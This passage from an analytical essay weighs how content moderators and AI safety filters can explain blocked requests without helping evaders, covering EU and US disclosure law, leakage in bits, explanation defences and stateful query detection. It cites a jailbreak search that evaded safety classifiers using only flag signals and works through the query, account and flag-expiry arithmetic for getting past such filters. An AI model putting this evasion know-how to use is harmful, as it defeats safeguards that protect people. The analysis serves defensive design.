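How well secrecy works depends on the restriction. Other users noticed within two days that Mekić was missing from search. Anyone can test for this by searching, as Leerssen points out, and a determined troll would. Demotion in a recommendation feed is much harder to detect, so Techdirt's objection is stronger there. But secrecy also keeps wrongly restricted people from complaining. The EU's legislators faced this trade-off when they included shadow banning in the recitals and exempted only commercial deception, so a troll who isn't selling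 anything still gets a statement of reasons.

Undisclosed restrictions can also be expensive for a platform. Leerssen cites a Belgian judgment that awarded the politician Tom Vandendriessche €27,279.03 because Meta had wrongly limited his visibility without telling him. The court relied on the GDPR's rules for automated decisions because the events predated the Digital Services Act.

The GDPR may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments, including one that would make it easier to refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. This could give platforms a new reason to refuse requests from suspected evaders, but perhaps also from journalists. In June 2026, van Bruggen still described revising and simplifying the GDPR as work the Dutch government intended to do with other countries.

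### What American lenders must say

American credit law has long required lenders to give reasons for decisions that are often based on a score. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't meet this requirement by saying only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or that the decision followed internal policy.

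The lender doesn't have to disclose the formula. According to the official commentary on the rule, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against them. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, or by how much. But the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, even if their link to creditworthiness isn't obvious.

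In that respect, the American notice reveals more about the decision rule than a European statement of reasons has to. If the forum were a lender, it would have to name what raised the score, such as "arrangements for collection", and not just state that its rules forbid sales. The member would then see why a gift had looked like a sale, and the dealer would know which part of the listing to change, but not by how much.

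If a lender's model has 30 factors and each notice names four of them in no particular order, there are 27,405 possible combinations. A notice can therefore reveal at most 14.7 bits, far more than a choice among five reason codes. Lenders can tolerate this because their factors are hard to fake. An applicant can't improve a payment history by describing it differently, and the lender can check it against outside records. Each application is also tied to a named person. A forum or safety filter has little to judge except the submitted text, and rewording text takes almost no effort. If legislators extended the American rule to moderation unchanged, notices would therefore give users much more information they could use to evade the filter.

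### Whether a blocked chatbot request counts

It is unclear whether Article 17 applies to chatbots. A service that saves conversations stores information that its users provide, so it may count as a hosting service, at least for that function. But a safety filter that blocks an answer doesn't remove, hide or demote anything the user has stored. The article also covers suspending a service "in whole or in part", but that wording fits a suspended account much better than a single refused request. Anthropic's short-lived hidden safeguard in Fable 5 also fits the article poorly, because it weakened the model's answers without affecting the users' own content.

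The GDPR applies more clearly. A request from an identifiable person is personal data. By the reasoning that the Dutch courts applied to Guano, a flag that an AI company records against that person's account is personal data too. Users can ask to see both. They have a right to an explanation only if an automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, and someone whose question about proteins goes to an older model will struggle to show such an effect. A scientist who loses an account needed for work has a better argument, similar to the one that succeeded for Mekić. Only individuals have this right, so a business that uses Claude through the API can't claim it for itself.

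Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and that significantly affect their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The high-risk uses are in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and don't include ordinary content moderation. Even with all of the Act's high-risk rules in force, a person whose request a general-purpose chatbot blocked would normally have no right to an explanation under Article 86. If a bank used the same model to assess loans, a rejected applicant could ask about the model's part in the rejection, but the explanation would cover the loan decision, not the safety filter.

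## Designing replies that reveal less

The law requires some operators to give reasons but lets them choose most of the wording. A forum explaining why it blocked the member's gift could name a policy, report a score or suggest an edit, and each would give the dealer different information to use. Many ways of limiting what a reply reveals hinder someone trying to copy the classifier, but fewer hinder someone who only wants to get one message through, because that takes much less information.

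### Naming the policy instead of the features

The safest informative reply gives a reason code and the relevant policy, such as "Reason: advertising. Members may not offer goods for sale." The dealer learns little from it, but the member doesn't get the clue about Saturday and has to guess why the forum mistook a gift for a sale.

The forum can reduce that loss by also telling the user how it understood the post, as in the earlier statement of reasons: "We took your post to be an offer of goods for sale." If the forum sends the same sentence for every post it blocks for advertising, the sentence reveals no more than the code does.

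Reason codes stop being safe when they become too specific. Suppose the forum replaces its four policy codes with "price", "delivery", "collection" and "contact details". The limit on what a reply can reveal is still 2.3 bits, but the new codes describe what the classifier reacted to, so a dealer who receives "collection" knows which part of the listing to rewrite. Designers can test a code by checking whether someone with only the post and the written policy could have chosen it. If not, the code reveals part of the learned rule.

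A post can also break several rules at once. If the forum lists every policy its classifiers flagged, an honest author can fix everything in one edit, but the dealer can track each classifier separately from draft to draft. With four policies, the forum has 16 possible replies, so each reply can reveal up to 4 bits. Naming only the most serious violation keeps the limit at 2.3 bits, but some honest authors will then need several rounds of editing.

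### True reasons that apply to few people

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes a compromise between disclosing the policy and disclosing the full learned rule, called Faithful Defense. It works for models made of explicit rules, which reject any case that meets every condition of at least one rule. If a lender quoted the rule that an applicant met, it would reveal the outcome for everyone else who meets that rule. Faithful Defense therefore adds further conditions that are true of the applicant. For example, if the rule rejects everyone with an income below $5,000, a young applicant might be told that the reason was "income below $5,000 and age 20 or under", which discloses nothing about older people with the same income.

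The software chooses the extra conditions so that the statement stays within a maximum length and fits as few people in the lender's data as possible. When an earlier explanation also fits a new applicant, the software repeats it, so the new query reveals no new reason. Zhong and colleagues report that the method protected models effectively in tests with three attack strategies and six ways of generating explanations. The models used structured records, not text.

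They call these reasons faithful because the lender could split its rule in two, one for people aged 20 or under and one for everyone else, without changing any decision. The narrow statement would then be a complete rule. The logic is sound, but most applicants would conclude that their age had counted against them, when in fact one who waited a year and applied again with the same income would get the same decision. An American lender whose rules never mention age might also struggle to defend the notice, because the reasons it gives must be factors its system scored.

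The method also does little against evasion. Suppose the forum blocks any post that both offers an item and arranges a collection, and adds three irrelevant facts about the post to the reason it gives. The dealer now sees five conditions, two of which matter. Changing either of those two escapes the rule, so a dealer who changes one condition at a time needs at most four attempts, unless another rule also catches the listing. The member may need just as many attempts and is more likely than the dealer to give up.

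### Rounded and withheld scores

A forum that reports scores in five bands of 20 points, instead of as whole numbers from 0 to 100, lowers the most each reply can reveal from 6.7 bits to 2.3. The dealer can no longer see that an edit took three points off a listing. But each boundary between bands acts as an extra threshold. A dealer whose listing scores 95 sees the band change when a draft falls below 80, before it reaches the 60 needed for publication, and learns which edits are worth pursuing.

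Withholding the score removes these intermediate signals. Tramèr and colleagues needed many times more queries to copy simple models when they couldn't see scores, and Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks on language models also took longer without word probabilities. The member loses little, because a score of 63 doesn't explain what was wrong. Knowing that the decision was close might encourage an appeal, though. The forum can still show the score to its own reviewers.

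Hiding the score fails if another part of the reply carries the same information. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test of MemGuard, which adds noise to a model's scores to stop outsiders from working out whose records it was trained on. Attackers who also received explanations could still distinguish those records from others well, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A forum that rounds its scores but still highlights the offending words reveals information in a similar way, although the attack on MemGuard was not an attempt to evade a filter.

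### Suggestions well inside the permitted region

A smallest-change explanation puts the suggested post exactly on the decision boundary. The operator can instead recommend a larger change, so that the suggested post would pass by a clear margin.

In the toy filter, which blocks posts when 3a + 4b exceeds 10, the nearest allowed post to the listing at (2, 2) is (1.52, 1.36), at a distance of 0.8. With a margin of 0.5, the suggested post is 0.5 farther in the same direction, at (1.22, 0.96), and scores 7.5. The step from the listing is (−0.78, −1.04), which keeps the ratio 3 to 4, so the dealer still learns the direction of the boundary. Otto and colleagues proved that for a linear model and this kind of distance, one such suggestion and one allow-or-block reply reveal the whole boundary if the user knows the margin. If the forum keeps the margin secret, the dealer can search along the line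 between the two posts and find the boundary to within 0.01 in eight queries.

The margin gives more protection when the operator minimises the plain sum of the changes, because this roughly doubles the number of queries needed to copy the model. These results are for ideal linear models and don't show how a margin would work in a large text classifier.

Someone who wants to publish one listing gets a suggestion that is even more certain to pass. It requires a change of 1.3 units instead of 0.8, but the dealer can reduce the extra change by testing posts in between. An honest user faces the same larger change and is less likely to look for a smaller one. On the forum, the advice might be to leave out any mention of collection, when removing "on Saturday" would have been enough.

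In return, the advice lasts longer. A post with a margin will probably still pass after the forum retrains its classifier, while one exactly on the boundary may fail. A margin also moves people out of the region where the right decision is least certain, which is where the extra mistakes came from in Fokkema and colleagues' bank example.

Whichever distance the operator uses, it should offer one suggestion at a time, because Aïvodji and colleagues found that offering several at once improves an attacker's copy of the classifier. An honest user who can't follow the suggestion could ask for another, which at least limits the extra disclosure to people who ask.

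### Advice that removes the violation

An operator can also restrict its advice to changes that make the content comply with the policy. The forum would not recommend deleting "on Saturday" from a sales listing, because the listing would still advertise a sale. It would recommend giving the item away or selling it on a site that allows sales.

The simplest way to do this is to write one standard text from the policy for each reason code, so that the advice reveals no more than the code does. Anthropic takes this approach in the alternatives it publishes for developers whose requests trigger its reasoning_extraction category. A forum that wants to tailor its advice could generate several possible edits, have a reviewer judge which of them would comply, and show only those. This is slower, and each tailored suggestion gives the dealer an example of a post that passes. Lowd and Meek's search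 starts from a message that passes and works back towards the one the evader wants to send, so a dealer could take the gift post the forum suggested and add the details of the sale back one at a time.

This design most helps people who broke a rule by accident. It does much less for members whose posts were flagged by mistake, because they have no violation to remove. If a reviewer finds no violation while preparing advice, the forum should publish the post instead of suggesting an edit. Standard advice such as "If you are giving the item away, say that it is free" would only frustrate a member who had already said so.

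The dealer can also pretend to follow the advice by calling the game free in the post and asking for payment in a private message. No reply can prevent this, because the classifier checks only the post.

### What random errors cost

The forum can also make its replies less informative by making some of them wrong. Suppose it reverses 10% of its decisions at random. It has to change the decision as well as the reply, because the dealer can see whether the listing appears.

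When allowed and blocked replies are equally likely, a reply that is wrong with probability p carries 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p. At p = 0.1, that is 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reply that is always correct, so the dealer needs about 1.9 times as many queries. More errors slow the search but also let more prohibited posts through by chance.

| Decisions reversed | Bits per reply | Queries needed, compared with no errors | Average submissions before a blocked text passes by luck |
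|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 times | 20 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 times | 10 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 times | 5 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 times | 3.3 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 34 times | 2.5 |

The last column shows why the scheme is unsuitable for a safety filter. At a 10% error rate, a dealer doesn't need to learn anything about the rule, because submitting the same listing fifty times gives a 99.5% chance that at least one copy gets through.

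Reversing decisions also harms honest users. In the earlier example of an AI service with a million requests, reversing 10% of the decisions would raise wrongful blocks from 9,999 to about 108,000 and missed prohibited requests from five to 14.

The operator could introduce errors in one direction only, blocking 10% of the posts it would have allowed but never publishing one it would have blocked. Random errors would then never let the dealer's prohibited posts through. But each reply would still carry 0.76 bits, so the dealer would need only about 1.3 times as many queries as with error-free replies, and the operator would still be blocking permitted posts for no reason.

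A dealer can also average out the errors if the forum draws a new random number for every submission. Sending the same text three times and taking the majority answer gives the right result 97% of the time. To prevent this, the forum can calculate the error from the text itself and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same answer. But trivially rewording the text produces a new random draw while leaving the classifier's score almost unchanged, so the dealer can take the majority answer from a handful of variants instead. The forum could ignore punctuation and capital letters when calculating the error, but it can't anticipate every paraphrase. Fixing the errors also makes them permanent, so the member's post stays blocked however often they resubmit it, and a prohibited text that happens to pass will pass for everyone who copies it.

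Adding noise only to the explanation leaves the decision intact, which is a clear improvement, but its record is mixed. In one image experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, slightly altering the explanations changed the accuracy of the attacker's copy by at most 0.65 percentage points. They warn that attackers can combine repeated noisy explanations, and that tests usually assume an attacker who doesn't adapt. DeepLeak, a set of methods that trim, mask or blur explanations, did better against a different threat. It cut what explanations revealed about whose records were in the training data by 46.5% to 95%, and reduced usefulness by an average of 3.3% or less, but this is little evidence of how well it would prevent evasion. For a text classifier, a noisy explanation would sometimes highlight the wrong words, and an honest author who rewrote them would still find the post blocked.

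### Private suggestions

Differential privacy uses noise in a more disciplined way, limiting how much any one person's record can affect a result, so the result reveals little about that person. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, applied it to the neural network that generates smallest-change suggestions, adding noise during training. They then simulated an attack by sending random inputs to a target model and training a copy on the suggestions it returned.

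On a dataset about people's risk of financial distress, copies made with ordinary suggestions agreed with the target on 83% to 87% of inputs after 50 to 200 queries. With private suggestions, agreement fell to 60% to 75%. The table compares private suggestions with no suggestions over the full range of queries tested. The last two columns show how far the suggestions moved the target's probability towards the desired answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

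| Data | Agreement, no suggestions | Agreement, private suggestions | Shift, ordinary suggestions | Shift, private suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial distress | 57–79% | 60–83% | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Card fraud | 60–81% | 63–82% | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| House prices | 59–75% | 59–68% | 0.63 | 0.68 |

The private suggestions helped the attacker hardly more than receiving none, and on the housing data they seem to have hindered the attacker. The drawback is that on two of the three datasets they moved the model's answer much less than non-private suggestions did, in one case half as far. Ezzeddine and colleagues don't report how often a suggestion reversed the decision, which is what a rejected applicant would most want to know. They also measured the quality of the suggestions on the attacker's random inputs, so the experiment doesn't show how good the suggestions would have been for an ordinary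 applicant.

Differential privacy doesn't guarantee this protection either. It protects the people in the training data, and Oksuz and colleagues point out that it isn't designed to keep a model confidential. The copies probably got worse because the suggestions got worse.

### Watermarks that expose a copy

Watermarking barely changes the suggestions and tries to identify copied models afterwards. In *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations*, Guo, Choudhury and colleagues (2024) slightly alter each suggested input so that a model trained on these suggestions becomes unusually confident about them. An operator who suspects that a rival has copied its model submits marked and unmarked versions of the same suggestions to the rival's model. If that model is significantly more confident about the marked ones, the operator has evidence of copying.

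Guo and colleagues tested this on 1,800 copied models, using four datasets of medical and financial records and three methods of generating suggestions. The marks made the suggested changes about 1.3% less likely to reverse the decision and 1.6% larger. The detector's average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged models that were copies with the share of copies it flagged, was 0.89 out of 1.

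That is less impressive than it sounds. Two-thirds of the test models had been trained on marked suggestions, so a detector that accused every model would have scored 0.80. One of the three methods of generating suggestions averaged 0.80 and scored only 0.52 on one dataset. The other two averaged 0.91 and 0.95, so the technique can work well, but that depends heavily on how the operator generates the suggestions. False accusations are also a danger. In one setting, an early version accused 48 of 50 innocent models, until the researchers added a term to the calculation that penalised marks which also affected innocent models.

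A watermark can help a company prove that a competitor stole its model. It is useless against a dealer who keeps the copy private or never makes one, because the operator has to query the copy and see its confidence scores to detect the watermark. Watermarking would also be hard to apply to advice about words, because it relies on changes too small to matter, which are possible with numbers but not with words.

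### A limit on leakage and its price

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed a defence for language models that guarantees a limit on leakage. They define leakage as the expected increase in an attacker's confidence in forbidden answers, so a reply that makes the attacker more confident in something harmless doesn't count. Each time, the system sends the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise sends something safe, such as an empty reply. To keep the expected leakage of one reply below a limit ε, the operator sets

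t = ε / L

where L is the most that any single real answer could leak on average. If L is already below ε, t is 1 and the system always answers.

The limits add up over repeated queries, so k queries leak at most kε in total, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another, which is zero in simple cases. Suppose a real answer could leak up to 2 bits and the operator wants to leak no more than 1 bit over 50 queries. Then ε is 1/50, or 0.02, and t is 0.02/2, or 0.01, so users receive an empty reply 99 times out of 100.

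Glukhov and colleagues proved that the usefulness of the service falls in the same proportion. If the safe reply is worth nothing to an honest user, the expected value of an answer is t times what it was. The operator can limit the defence to suspicious requests, but a student who makes such a request loses as much as an attacker. L is also difficult to calculate, because it covers the worst possible combination of question and prior knowledge.

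A forum could use the same method for explanations, publishing or blocking posts as usual but giving a detailed reason only some of the time. That would be much less harmful than withholding answers at random, because members who didn't get a detailed reason would still get the policy text. But it would be arbitrary, since members would learn how to fix their posts only by chance. A persistent dealer would also get a detailed reason eventually.

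Their second bound is more helpful to a designer. It covers every defence that keeps leakage below ε, not just random silence. A reply can be very useful to an honest user only if the user and the attacker want to know different things, or if the reply leads the attacker towards a harmless conclusion. Knowing that "on Saturday" triggered the block helps the dealer as much as the member, so no scheme can reveal it to the member while hiding it from the dealer. The member also wants to know how to get a person to look at the post, which is useless to someone whose listing really does break the rules.

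The bounds are mathematical results about language models' answers and don't show how well the defence would work in practice. The experiments on private and watermarked suggestions used tables of records, and the failed attempt to disguise explanations used images. None used text, so an operator of a text classifier would have little evidence that any of these defences would work for them.

### Worse answers and weaker models

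Unlike most forums, a safety filter can give a suspicious user a weaker answer instead of none. It can do this silently, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable 5, or with a notice.

Degrading answers without notice hides the filter's decision only partly, because a user can test the quality of the answers. Suppose normal answers fail some check 20% of the time and degraded ones fail 60% of the time. If the user thinks each kind is equally likely, testing one answer gives 0.12 bits of information about whether the filter degraded it, compared with 1 bit from a notice. An evader therefore needs roughly eight times as many queries to learn the same amount, which is a larger obstacle than 10% random errors create.

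Giving a bad answer instead of a refusal harms honest users whose requests are flagged by mistake. They may trust the answer and never report the error, so the operator can't use those false positives to correct the classifier.

When a switch to a weaker model is visible, the user learns that it happened and, in some cases, which category caused it. An evader can therefore test rewordings by checking whether each one triggers a switch. But honest users still get help, so the filter can be stricter. If the weaker model's answer is 80% as useful to someone with a harmless request, a wrongful switch does a fifth as much harm as a wrongful block. The operator can then accept five times as many false positives for the same total harm, and use a broader rule that is harder to evade.

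Switching users to a weaker model is only as safe as that model. If it can also give dangerous help, evaders can target it instead, and its filters may be looser. The switch also offers little to people whose work needs the stronger model, who will run into the filter most often. The nearest equivalent on a forum is to show a doubtful post to fewer people and tell its author that its reach has been limited.

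### Detail after an appeal or an identity check

An operator can give everyone a reason code at once and reserve further detail for people who appeal to a human reviewer or prove who they are. Human review delays a user who needs one detailed answer much less than someone looking for ways around the filter, who may need fifty. If each review takes a day, collecting fifty answers one after another would take fifty days.

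Users often don't need a detailed explanation if they can appeal. A reviewer who sees that the game is free can publish the post without telling the member what triggered the classifier. The reviewer rejects the dealer's appeal and can explain why by referring to the policy. Publishing the gift post shows that such posts are allowed, but that is already in the written rules.

Delay is the main drawback for honest users. If the member wants someone to collect the game on Saturday and the review finishes on Monday, winning the appeal comes too late to help. Many people won't appeal, especially if they doubt that anyone will read the appeal. Reviewers also make mistakes, and a hurried one may just confirm the software's decision.

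Identity checks allow faster answers because an operator can automatically give detailed reasons to people it can hold responsible. Anthropic plans to vet biology researchers individually for a similar reason. But identity checks exclude people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as someone asking about abuse at home. Verifying a user's identity also doesn't prove that their intentions are honest, and a verified user can pass an explanation to someone who isn't verified. Because attackers can use explanations written for someone else, Oksuz and colleagues recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data, with limits on who can read them and how long the operator keeps them. They list these access controls as proposals not yet tested against the attacks they survey.

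The Digital Services Act requires a statement of reasons at the start, and neither route can replace it. A forum covered by the Act can therefore hold back only details that the statement doesn't have to include.

### One blocked post, four replies

The member's post reads, "I have a spare copy of the game, free to anyone who can pick it up on Saturday." The dealer's listing is the same length but really is a sale. The limits in bits assume that there are four reason codes and that the smallest change is chosen from deletions of one word or two neighbouring words.

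| What the forum does | What the dealer can learn | Use to the member | Fit with EU rules on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides the post without notice | At most 1 bit, after checking from a second account | None: nobody answers the offer, and the member doesn't know why | Usually unlawful |
| "Our rules forbid sales, and our software took your post for one. You can ask a person to review it." | At most 2.3 bits, and nothing about which words counted | Publication after a review, if it comes before Saturday | Good, once the forum adds the other required details |
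| "Our rules forbid sales. If you are giving the item away, say that it is free." | At most 2.3 bits, because the advice is the same for everyone with this code | Little: the post already says so | Incomplete without a way to challenge the decision |
| "We would have published this without 'on Saturday'." | At most 5.2 bits, including an edit that may get the listing through | Publication at once, but without the day | Insufficient alone, because it names no rule |

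The reply that offers a review is the best general choice for the forum, because it lets a member contest the decision without showing the dealer what to edit. The reply that names the smallest change is faster, and a forum that cares more about speed than about a few stray advertisements could reasonably prefer it. An AI company guarding against dangerous biology couldn't reasonably do the same, because one successful edit might be all an attacker needs. The company could instead combine the reason code with a visible switch to a weaker model, so that a student with a harmless question gets an answer without waiting for a reviewer.

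The review also helps the forum improve its classifier, because every successful appeal provides a post that the classifier got wrong, along with the correct label. If the forum retrains on enough of these, the classifier should stop treating a collection day as a sign of a sale. The member could then post their next gift without having to appeal, and deleting "on Saturday" would no longer help the dealer.

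## Detecting and limiting repeated attempts

A sender who gets a bare refusal still learns that a particular text failed, and someone who can send enough texts may need no other information to evade the filter. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026), Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford reported that an automated search evaded two leading safety filters using only whether each query was flagged. The search took about 660,000 queries, costing about $330, against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries, costing about $210, against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and so many flags would probably have led to suspension on ordinary accounts.

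AISI recommends that operators monitor patterns across queries, because it is hard to stop such a search by judging each exchange alone. Security researchers call this stateful detection. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed countermeasures to this attack, though AISI doesn't describe them or give detection rates.

### Limits on queries and on flags

The simplest limit is a cap on how many queries an account can send in a given time. Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute in 2019, according to Chen, Carlini and Wagner's *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). At that rate, 660,000 queries take about six hours. With a cap of 100 a day, they would take 18 years on one account, or 66 days on 100 accounts. But many honest developers need far more than 100 a day. The forum can set a tighter cap because few members post often. At three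 posts a day, the dealer's fifty attempts would take 17 days.

Limiting users by how many flags they get, rather than how many queries they send, restricts people whose messages the classifier keeps blocking. Many flags are much better evidence of misuse than one, since most blocked requests can be harmless when misuse is rare. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, and each request is an independent draw. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests gets one flag on average, and the chance of getting ten or more is about one in 13 million. An evader who has half of all drafts blocked reaches ten flags after about 20 queries.

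Real flags are not independent, though. Someone who writes about viruses for a living triggers the same filter every day. Claude Fable 5's filters stopped about a fifth of its attempts at one set of programming tasks, so a programmer who did only that kind of work would get 50 flags in about 240 attempts.

Even a user with ordinary interests will eventually reach any fixed total of flags, because detectors sometimes flag harmless exchanges. *Target-free* detectors that monitor a language model as it writes can do this fairly often. *TERM* (2026) compares several signals at thresholds calibrated to flag at most 5% of harmless exchanges. The table shows how long an honest user who sends 20 requests a day would take, on average, to collect 50 flags.

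| Harmless requests flagged | Requests before 50 flags | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 days |
| 1% | 5,000 | 8 months |
| 0.05% | 100,000 | 14 years |

An operator can let flags expire to avoid suspending long-term users for false flags that accumulate over time. With a 1% error rate and a 30-day window, a user who sends 20 messages a day would have about six false flags on record at any time.

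### How many accounts an evader needs

Suppose an evader's search produces 500,000 flagged queries and the operator suspends an account after 50 flags. The evader then needs 500,000 / 50 = 10,000 accounts. This is not an estimate for the AISI experiment, because AISI doesn't count its flagged queries separately.

The calculation assumes that evaders can carry what they learned from one account to the next, which they can because they have their own records of the replies. Otherwise, no search that needed more than 50 flags would finish. Pooling results therefore doesn't reduce the 10,000 accounts needed, but it lets people divide them up. For example, 200 people could contribute 50 accounts each, and a technique that works for many requests would be useful to all of them.

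Identity checks make each account more expensive to open. If a check raises the cost per account from 50 cents to $50, 10,000 accounts cost $500,000 instead of $5,000. A check that reliably limited each person to one account would force an evader who wanted that many to recruit 10,000 people or use other people's identities.

Shared accounts weaken this protection. In *Chinese Codex API Resellers Have a New Problem*, Schmalbach describes services that sell cheap access to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, by routing customers through many ChatGPT subscriptions. Evaders who bought access this way would not have to open the accounts or pass the checks. Their flagged requests would be scattered among other customers' requests, and each suspension would also cut off people who had done nothing wrong.

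Expiring flags help patient evaders as well as honest users. If flags expire after 30 days, 500 accounts that each stopped at 49 flags a month could complete the search in about 20 months without any suspensions. The operator might have retrained the filter several times by then.

The number of accounts also depends on how much each reply reveals, because a more informative reply shortens the search.

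| Flagged queries needed | Accounts, if suspension follows 50 flags | Accounts, if suspension follows 10 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 50 | 1 | 5 |

If a detailed explanation cut the number of attempts an evader needed by a factor of 100, as scores did for some of the simple models that Tramèr and colleagues copied, the evader would need 100 accounts instead of 10,000. A forum dealer who needs only fifty attempts can make them all from one account. Account limits therefore work best against long searches, and detailed explanations make the limits less effective by shortening the search.

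### Comparing new queries with old ones

Someone trying to evade a filter usually submits many versions of the same thing, so an operator can look for similar queries as well as count flags. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed looking for similar queries to image classifiers, where an attacker makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it.

Their system reduces each image to a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar lists. For each new query, it measures the average distance to the 50 nearest of the account's recent queries. If that distance is too small, the operator cancels the account. The researchers set the cut-off so that the system would flag 0.1% of the images in a standard collection if someone submitted them all in random order.

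The researchers then ran two existing attacks on a classifier of small photographs. One took 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 detections, and the other took 14,720 and triggered 288. Both were detected about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible, because the system needs 50 earlier images for comparison and starts afresh after each detection. When the researchers made the queries look less alike, the most effective version triggered 97 detections, or one for every 138 queries. It succeeded in 76% of attempts, but the attacker would still have needed about 97 accounts to produce one mislabelled picture.

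Cancelling an account can leak information about the detector. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker could learn about 5.6 bits from each cancelled account by noting which query triggered the cancellation. They suggested delaying the cancellation, for example until the account's query count next reached a power of two. That lowers the limit to about 4.4 bits for accounts that make no more than a million queries, but an attacker might then need only half as many accounts.

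*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects repeated attempts without relying on accounts. It rounds each image's colour values, cuts the image into overlapping segments, and converts each segment to a code that is hard to turn back into the original. It keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 match the fingerprint of any earlier query, from any account, it rejects the new query.

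The researchers tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within seven queries. The table compares the two systems on the only image collection on which Li and colleagues tested both.

| | Chen and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Compares a query with | The same account's recent queries | Recent queries from all accounts |
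| False alarms | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Response | Cancel the account | Reject the query |
| Attack queries caught | 1.0–1.8% | 69–99.6% |
| Attacks that succeeded when the attacker kept switching accounts | 78–100% | None within 100,000 queries |

The low share in the first column mostly results from the design, since one detection in 51 queries is just under 2%. That rate would be enough if losing an account were a serious setback for the attacker, but not if the attacker has many others.

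Rejecting a query also harms an innocent customer less than cancelling their account. If 0.1% of harmless queries trigger a detection, independently of one another, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless images has a 63% chance of triggering at least one detection. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, that customer would lose the account. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the customer would have to send one image again, perhaps after altering it.

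Both false-alarm rates are probably lower than they would be in real use, because the harmless queries were unrelated pictures. Honest users may submit similar items, such as twenty photographs of the same damaged car or several drafts of the same post.

Blacklight also did worse when attacks used very few queries. Li and colleagues removed queries from their recorded attacks to simulate future methods that need fewer. When 50 queries remained, Blacklight still detected 89% to 100% of attacks, depending on the type. When ten remained, it detected only 31% of one type and 48% of another, but at least 91% of the other three. An explanation that shortens an attacker's search also leaves fewer queries for a detector to work with.

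### Why text is harder to compare

Plagiarism and spam detection software used fingerprints on text before Blacklight applied them to images. The member's post about the spare game has 18 words, which make 16 overlapping groups of three. Removing "on Saturday" leaves 14 groups, all of which appear in the original, so a comparison would easily match the two versions. But "Spare board game going free, collection this weekend" makes the same offer and shares no group of three words with the original.

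An operator could instead compare meanings, which would match paraphrases but also unrelated people who want the same thing, such as a class of students asking about proteins the night before an exam. Image attackers are easier to tell apart from other users because they need the final picture to look almost exactly like the first one. When Li and colleagues let attackers change the picture four times as much, detection of two kinds of attack fell to 40%, and someone rewording a request has even more freedom than those attackers had.

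Later work weakened the results on images too. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) found that attackers who adapted to the defence did much better against four similarity-based systems, including both of those above. The attacks still succeeded at a high rate after the researchers modified the defences in several ways. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these systems can detect for a given rate of false alarms, so choosing a better cut-off can't by itself remove the tradeoff between detection and false alarms.

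*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that a newer image detector held up better. An adaptive attack could still fool the classifier in the paper's tests, but only by adding so much visual noise that the image was useless to the attacker. This is encouraging for images, but a text request different enough to escape comparison might still be useful to its sender.

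Published tests of such comparisons on language models are hard to find. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (2026) reviews methods that classify prompts, alter them slightly to see whether the answer changes, or examine the model's internal activity. All of these assess one prompt at a time, as do the signals in *TERM*. AISI bases its advice to monitor across queries on the large number of flags its search produced. This evidence is a good reason to expect monitoring to work against similar searches, but it includes no false-alarm rate and has little bearing on someone who needs only ten attempts.

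### Estimating what a customer has learned

An operator can also estimate how well a customer could have copied the classifier from the replies so far. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) presents two ways to do this for decision trees.

In one, the operator trains its own tree on the customer's queries and replies, then measures how much uncertainty that tree removes from a set of labelled examples. The customer's score is

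100 × (uncertainty removed by the customer's tree) / (uncertainty removed by the real tree)

Suppose half of the forum's example posts break the rules, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each, and the forum's tree removes all of it. A tree trained on the dealer's replies sorts the examples into two equal groups, one in which 90% break the rules and one in which 90% don't. This leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per post. The dealer's tree has therefore removed about 0.53 of the 1 bit, which gives the dealer a score of 53%.

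The other method needs less storage. For each end point of the real tree, the operator records only the lowest and highest values of each feature that the customer has tried. These ranges define a box. The operator then calculates how much of the input space the boxes cover, giving more weight to decisions that are common in the training data.

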